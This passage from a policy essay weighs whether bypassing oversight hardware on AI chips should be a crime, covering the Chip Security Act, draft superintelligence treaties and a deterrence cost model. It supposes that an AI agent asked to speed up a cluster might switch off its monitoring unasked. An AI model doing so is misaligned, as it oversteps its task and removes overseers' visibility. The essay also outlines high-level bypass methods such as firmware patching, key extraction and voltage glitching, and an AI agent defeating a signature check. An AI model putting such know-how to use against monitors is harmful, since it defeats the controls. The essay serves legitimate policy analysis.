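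The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalled that Nvidia's staff reacted in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026)). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The two statements may be compatible, since a company might be able to build a location check without knowing how well it would survive a determined attack.

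Chipmakers also have a security argument. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer wrote that its chips had no kill switches or back doors and should not have them, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. This argument is strong against a mechanism that can stop a chip remotely and much weaker against one that only answers a timed signal. Chipmakers risk losing sales too, since foreign customers may prefer hardware that does not send information to the US government. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in a chip it sold in China.

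Stanciuc describes Nvidia's November 2026 programme as a shift from its past opposition to tighter controls. The company said it trusted Congress to set limits on exports to countries of concern. Its resellers worry about delays. Richard Rudometkin, whose company sells servers in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed screening now face further checks. He would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval.

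Beijing objected in July 2026, when lawmakers moved to add the bill and two other export measures to the defence authorisation (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). One of those measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The other, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips.

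*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (Marketplace, 2026) links Congress's renewed interest in restricting chip sales to the investigation of Nvidia's business dealings. Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott backed the three chip measures for the defense bill for the first time on 3 December (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three, so Scott's approval was the last one needed (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

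As of 4 December negotiators had not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it. Faisal describes the chip security part as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which is closer to the June amendment than to the 2025 bill. It is not yet known whether the final text keeps the clause on export control violations or adds a ban on tampering. If the June deadlines became law at the end of December 2026, the Commerce Department would have until the end of 2027 to issue its main rule and could take until the end of 2030 to require the enhanced mechanisms.

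## Would a computation-oversight regime need to make bypassing a crime?

The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would leave the Commerce Department to decide whether disabling a chip's location check is an offence. A regime that limited what chips may compute, as well as where they may go, would face the same choice with more at stake. Few writers on oversight hardware have argued directly for or against criminal penalties, but much of the argument on both sides can be drawn from their views on attackers, inspectors and toolmakers.

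### The case for an offence

No known design would stop every attacker. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms and divided likely attackers into three groups. Companies trying to avoid the cost of compliance would mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence checks. Well-funded groups in permissive countries could also extract a chip's keys by measuring its power use, or disturb its voltage while it checks a licence. States could edit a chip's circuits in a laboratory or, more seriously, plant a back door in a whole production run at the factory.

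Ansari concludes that the hardware can be breakable as long as a bypass costs the first two groups more than compliance and leaves detectable evidence when a state attempts one. A legal penalty adds to the cost of a bypass, so it can make up for some weakness in the hardware. Evidence of tampering is also of little use unless an authority has the power to act on it.

People also share bypasses, and AI is making each new one cheaper to develop. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (Mandel, Choksi and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which AI models reverse engineer unfamiliar programs. GPT-5.5 fully solved 4 per cent of the problems. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra solved 57 per cent at about $13.50 per program, although it refused some of the tasks. In July 2026, the owner of a locked laptop gave an AI agent a copy of the machine's firmware. Without breaking the maker's digital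 signature, the agent found the routine that checks it and changed one byte so that the check always succeeds.

Engineers try to contain such breaks by giving every device its own key. Mandel and colleagues describe an energy meter that became useless when its maker went bankrupt, until its owner broke into it with an AI agent's help. Each meter has a different key, so no single tool unlocks them all, and an attacker must start again on each device. But other owners can repeat the method with their own agents, which takes much less skill than breaking into a device used to.

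Making bypassing a crime would also help investigators. In the United States, police normally need evidence of a crime to get a search warrant, and judges may authorise wiretaps only for crimes on a statutory list. Extradition usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. A regulator can inspect a licensed data centre without these powers, but it may need them to find sites that never applied for a licence.

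*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, contains a draft treaty to halt the development of AI that far surpasses humans at all mental tasks. It rates satellite images and electricity records as useful for finding clusters of 10,000 chips but not clusters of 100. For the small clusters it recommends sting operations and monitoring of the black market, which are police methods. If tampering were not an offence, police would need grounds to suspect something else, such as a forbidden training run, which a successful bypass would hide.

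Sellers of a bypass are easier to catch than its users, as Mandel and colleagues note and as the console cases showed. This is less true for data-centre chips, because a seller with a dozen wealthy customers doesn't need to advertise. A criminal ban would at least let undercover agents pose as customers.

The threat of prison also affects people whom a corporate fine does not. A fine falls mainly on a company's shareholders, while an engineer told to falsify a chip's reports may lose nothing. If she could go to prison for it, she would have a strong personal reason to refuse, and perhaps to report the request.

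### The case for licences and inspectors

The main argument against a new crime is that the regulator could know every important operator by name. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that only a handful of developers work at the frontier of AI, typically using very large numbers of chips. They think overseeing these developers is more feasible and more desirable than overseeing the many start-ups and universities that use the same hardware.

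Inspectors are also available sooner than secure chips. Ansari considers physical inspection ready to use now, whereas chips with built-in off-switches still need research and development. Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors continuous access to the chips, because owners could probably exploit flaws in current hardware to escape remote monitoring. They point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. The same arrangement at 300 data centres would take 600 people.

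Civil law also demands less proof. A regulator usually has to show only that a violation is more likely than not, and a statute can make an operator liable for a disabled monitor regardless of who disabled it or why. The MIRI draft goes further and requires the operator to power off the hardware, without proof of tampering, if inspectors cannot get sufficient assurance about what it is doing. For a company with $300 million worth of chips, an idle data centre is an immediate and heavy loss, while a prosecution can take years.

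The penalty for bypassing could also be built into the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips in a secure enclosure that destroys their capabilities if someone breaks it open, and estimates that such chips are one to five years away. This would work against an owner whom no court can reach. But unlike a court, the enclosure cannot distinguish an attacker from a careless technician.

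A criminal ban could also deter researchers from finding and reporting flaws. Researchers already abandon projects or withhold findings for fear of legal trouble. An undisclosed flaw in a film lock may reduce a studio's sales, but one in oversight hardware may lead a government to rely on false reports about a rival's AI projects. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to the hardware itself, calling on-chip governance a government-mandated security vulnerability in all frontier AI hardware and, at worst, a back door for surveillance. Anyone who shares that worry should want more outsiders testing the chips, and would have good reason to oppose a law that put those testers at risk of prison.

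Given these arguments, criminal law would be a poor substitute for inspection, but a regulator might still need it because smugglers, toolmakers and companies that never declared their chips have no licence to revoke. A regulator might also hesitate to close a large cloud provider that hospitals and banks depend on. Prosecuting the managers who ordered the bypass would punish them without cutting off the provider's customers.

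### What the draft treaties ask states to punish

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the institute's draft as one example of an agreement to prohibit superintelligence. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. It would also move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) into declared and monitored sites.

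No article makes it a crime to tamper with the monitoring equipment. The closest is Article IX, which requires each state to have an agency that penalises people and organisations for conducting restricted research. The penalties must be proportionate and severe enough to deter, and each state must pass any statutes needed. The version of Article IX on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence, is no more specific about the kind of penalty. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues say that penalties may need to be severe, and cite the fines and prison terms that the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set for leaking nuclear secrets.

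Whether Article IX would cover a bypass depends on the definition of restricted research in Article VIII. That definition includes research that would "undermine verification of compliance", which plausibly covers an engineer's search for a way to falsify a chip's reports. But the listed examples concern training methods and chip design, not attacks on monitoring. And a technician who unplugs a camera or installs someone else's bypass isn't doing research, so the clause fits them less well than it fits the bypass's inventor.

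Other parts of the draft treat evasion as a violation. They protect whistleblowers who report "evasion of verification" or false declarations, and forbid states from interfering with one another's satellites and other means of surveillance. But the draft leaves each state to decide what happens to an individual who helps deceive the inspectors.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is even less specific. Its draft would require states to prohibit AI systems above a similar threshold, take "appropriate measures" to enforce the treaty, and report where they keep large concentrations of advanced hardware. It does not require states to make anything a crime, though they could add rules of their own.

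The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which Scher and colleagues borrowed several mechanisms, is more demanding. Its Article VII requires each member to enact penal legislation against the activities the treaty prohibits. A treaty on computing power could require its members to criminalise deliberately disabling or deceiving monitoring equipment. Members could then not fulfil their duty with a token fine, though they could still decline to prosecute.

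### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how large a penalty would have to be. Suppose a bypass costs $5 million to develop and $200 per chip to apply. Each unlocked chip earns its owner an extra $10,000 by doing work that the regime forbids.

If a bypass costs $5 million to develop and $200 per chip to apply, and gains the owner $10,000 per chip, the owner needs at least 511 chips to make a profit. An owner of 100 chips would spend $50,200 per chip and lose money. An owner of 10,000 chips would spend $700 per chip and net $9,300 on each, or $93 million in all.

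If there is a 10 per cent chance that the authorities detect the bypass and punish the owner, the penalty has to exceed $93,000 per chip for the expected penalty to exceed the net gain of $9,300. In general, the minimum penalty is the net gain divided by the chance of punishment. The economist Gary Becker made this way of reasoning about crime standard in 1968.

| Chance of detection and punishment | Minimum penalty per chip | Minimum for 10,000 chips |
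|---|---|---|
| 1% | $930,000 | $9.3 billion |
| 10% | $93,000 | $930 million |
| 50% | $18,600 | $186 million |
| 90% | $10,333 | $103 million |

These figures assume that an owner who is caught keeps the $10,000. If the authorities also confiscate it, the minimum at a 10 per cent chance falls to $83,000 per chip.

By this measure, some existing penalties are far too small. The highest statutory damages under Section 1201 are $2,500 per act, which would not deter this owner even if punishment were certain. The export control statute allows a civil penalty of twice the transaction's value, or $60,000 per chip if each chip costs $30,000. That would deter the owner if the chance of punishment were above 15.5 per cent. The threat of losing a licence could also be enough. If the licence is worth $1 billion in future profits, a 10 per cent chance of losing it costs the owner $100 million on average,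 slightly more than the bypass earns.

Better hardware reduces the penalty needed to deter bypassing. Suppose a sealed enclosure raises the labour cost of bypassing the lock on each chip from $200 to $5,200. The owner of 10,000 chips then nets $4,300 per chip, and at a 10 per cent chance of punishment, a penalty of $43,000 per chip is enough to offset that gain. At those odds, each extra dollar of labour per chip lowers the penalty needed by ten dollars per chip.

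Cheaper reverse engineering mainly makes a bypass worthwhile for more small owners, which gives the regulator a new problem. If AI cuts the development cost from $5 million to $50,000, the break-even point drops from 511 chips to 6. An owner of 10,000 chips gains little from the saving, and the penalty needed to deter that owner rises only from $93,000 to $97,950 per chip.

Selling a bypass tool has a similar effect. Suppose the developer spends $5 million on the bypass and sells it to 50 owners with 200 chips each, none of whom could profitably develop one alone. At $2,000 per chip, the developer takes in $20 million, for a profit of $15 million, and each buyer still nets $7,800 per chip. If small buyers face only a 2 per cent chance of punishment, the penalty needed to deter one is $390,000 per chip, or $78 million for a buyer whose chips cost $6 million.

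No such buyer could pay that, and a fine larger than the defendant's wealth adds no deterrence. Prison can add some, which is one of the better arguments for a criminal offence. The developer is easier to deter. If dealing with 50 strangers exposes him to a 50 per cent chance of punishment, any penalty above $30 million removes his expected profit. Prosecutors would also need only one case instead of 50. But if he or one of his customers posts the tool online for free, anyone who owns even one chip can gain $9,800 from it, and there are no longer any sales profits for a fine to take away.

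Criminal penalties cannot deter an attacker whom no court can reach, because the chance of punishment is zero. The only remaining deterrents are the cost of defeating the hardware and whatever other governments and suppliers can withhold. If exposure would cut the attacker off from future chips that it values at $1 billion, a 10 per cent chance of exposure would again be just enough to deter it.

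The example assumes that every attacker weighs financial gains and losses and knows the odds of punishment. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the potential power of large AI models might give some actors a strong incentive to evade the hardware. Someone who expects a decisive commercial or military advantage might value an unlocked chip at $1 million. If the chance of punishment were 10 per cent, deterring them would require a penalty of about $10 million per chip, more than almost any defendant could pay.

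### Data centres, home computers and rival states

A regime that covered only a few hundred large data centres could rely mainly on licences. Inspectors on site would raise the chance of detection well above 10 per cent, which would deter violations more than any plausible increase in fines. The regime would still need a criminal offence for people who lie to the inspectors and operators who hide a site.

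The number of sites depends on where the threshold is set. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to register clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day of an agreement and clusters of more than 1,000 by the tenth day. They expect clusters of 16 to take until the second year, although their treaty text gives states 120 days to find them all. Developers can also spread training across several sites. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Ansari also cites a calculation that one well-known training run could have been split into 58 smaller ones to avoid attention.

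If the rules reached consumer devices, they would affect millions of people who have nothing to do with dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability to a third each year. At that rate, within about two and a half years one chip could do work that takes 16 today. They doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think trying would be morally undesirable, which is partly why they argue for restricting research into better algorithms.

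A criminal ban would be least suitable for home computers. Police could not check them routinely, so they would catch a few users more or less by chance, as with the owners of altered diesel pickups. The law would also threaten people who unlock their own machines to repair them or run different software. Controls on the sale of large numbers of chips would be easier to enforce, since a buyer assembling a forbidden cluster has to get the chips from someone.

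Rival states are the opposite case, since there are few of them and no court has authority over them. Under the MIRI draft, an executive council, initially the United States and China, could demand extra monitoring, require a state to give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, states could sabotage or destroy the equipment. Scher and colleagues also suggest in a footnote that states might extend the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. But neither the United States nor China belongs to the International Criminal Court, so the court could not normally try an American or Chinese researcher for work done at home unless the UN Security Council referred the case, and both countries can veto a referral.

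A national offence is still useful in a state that intends to keep its promise, because that state has to control its companies. But a government that is cheating will not prosecute its engineers, so other states could learn very little from an absence of prosecutions.

### Choices for whoever drafts the offence

If the offence required no intent, a technician who accidentally cut off the reports from a rack of chips while replacing a faulty network card would be a criminal. If prosecutors had to prove that a defendant knew he was breaking the law, as they had to in *Reichert*, some deliberate offenders would escape conviction. A reasonable middle course is to require proof that the person knew what the equipment was for and meant to disable it or feed it false information. Careless failures would remain a civil matter for the operator.

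The operator's civil duty becomes more important when AI agents run the machines. An agent told to make a cluster faster might switch off the monitoring without being asked. Mandel and colleagues regard it as a serious open question whether the user of an AI tool, its supplier, both or neither violates Section 1201 when the tool circumvents a lock. A rule that the operator must keep the hardware working avoids this question in most cases. Prosecutors would have to answer it only when they suspected that someone had wanted the agent to switch off the monitoring.

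As in the copyright dispute over whether circumvention must be connected to infringement, lawmakers would have to decide whether prosecutors must prove that a bypass concealed forbidden computation. Requiring that proof would protect anyone whose bypass was thorough enough to destroy the record of what the chips computed. Without the requirement, the offence would cover an owner who disabled the reports to protect customers' privacy. A legislature could set a moderate penalty for tampering alone and a much heavier one if prosecutors also prove forbidden computation. It could also exempt anyone whose chips fall below the regime's size threshold.

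The offence should also cover only the bypassing of functions that the regime requires. O'Gara and colleagues count it as an advantage that chip companies could use the same mechanisms to enforce their own terms of service, such as bans on using cheap gaming chips in data centres. If the criminal law protected those restrictions too, chip companies could use it against customers and rivals, much as makers of garage door openers and toner cartridges tried to use Section 1201.

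A ban on circumvention tools would need to cover free ones, since one free release can do more damage than many sales. Section 1204 does not cover people who seek no gain. But a broad definition of these tools would include ordinary engineering software. Mandel and colleagues note that Section 1201's three tests cover programs built for circumvention but not general-purpose tools such as Ghidra, the US National Security Agency's reverse engineering program. A new law could use the same tests and also require that the supplier know the tool defeats oversight hardware. American courts have accepted bans on code because of what it does when it runs, but a ban on describing a flaw in words would be much harder to defend against a free speech challenge.

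Researchers need an exception that covers their tools as well as the act of circumvention. Section 1201's exemptions permit only individual acts, which Xiao and Sellars call a significant remaining problem for research. A better safe harbour would let a researcher bypass the lock on a chip she may lawfully test, share the method with the regulator, the maker and other researchers, and publish it after a fixed delay. The delay could be longer when no software update can repair the flaw, but it needs a limit, or a maker could postpone publication forever.

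The MIRI draft would ban research that undermines verification, which could include testing the monitors. Officials could allow such testing by classifying it as "controlled" research, which they monitor, instead of "prohibited". The draft would also have states set up secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries.

A regulator could also pay researchers to report flaws. In the example above, the owner of 10,000 chips would gain $98 million from a ready-made bypass, before any penalty, but could develop one for $5 million. Unless he is in a hurry, he has little reason to pay a researcher much more than that. A legal bounty of around $5 million could therefore compete with his offer, though a dishonest researcher might earn more by selling to several buyers.

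Whether the ban expires matters because thresholds that suit today's chips may not suit later ones. Section 1201's exemptions lapse after three years, while its ban continues indefinitely. A law on oversight hardware could do the reverse, making the research exception permanent and letting the ban lapse unless the legislature renews it. Attackers might then develop a bypass and wait for the ban to lapse before using it, so the duty to keep existing chips monitored should continue after that date. The restrictions on each chip also need an end point. Under the MIRI draft, even a broken chip counts as working until officials certify its destruction. A national law could instead let the regulator release obsolete chips from the restrictions, after which their owners could unlock them freely.

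Finally, the law must specify who may bring a case. If only the chip's maker could sue, enforcement would depend on a company that may not want to offend its customers. If any injured person could sue, as under Section 1201, competitors might do so to disrupt one another. The regulator is the natural plaintiff, with prosecutors handling deliberate tampering. A useful addition would be a rule like the American False Claims Act, which lets a private person who knows of a fraud against the government sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. Such a rule would reward an engineer who reports that her employer has falsified the reports from its chips. Scher and colleagues considered paying whistleblowers under their treaty but noted that other states might see this as paying citizens to betray their own countries. That objection does not apply when a government rewards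 its own citizens.
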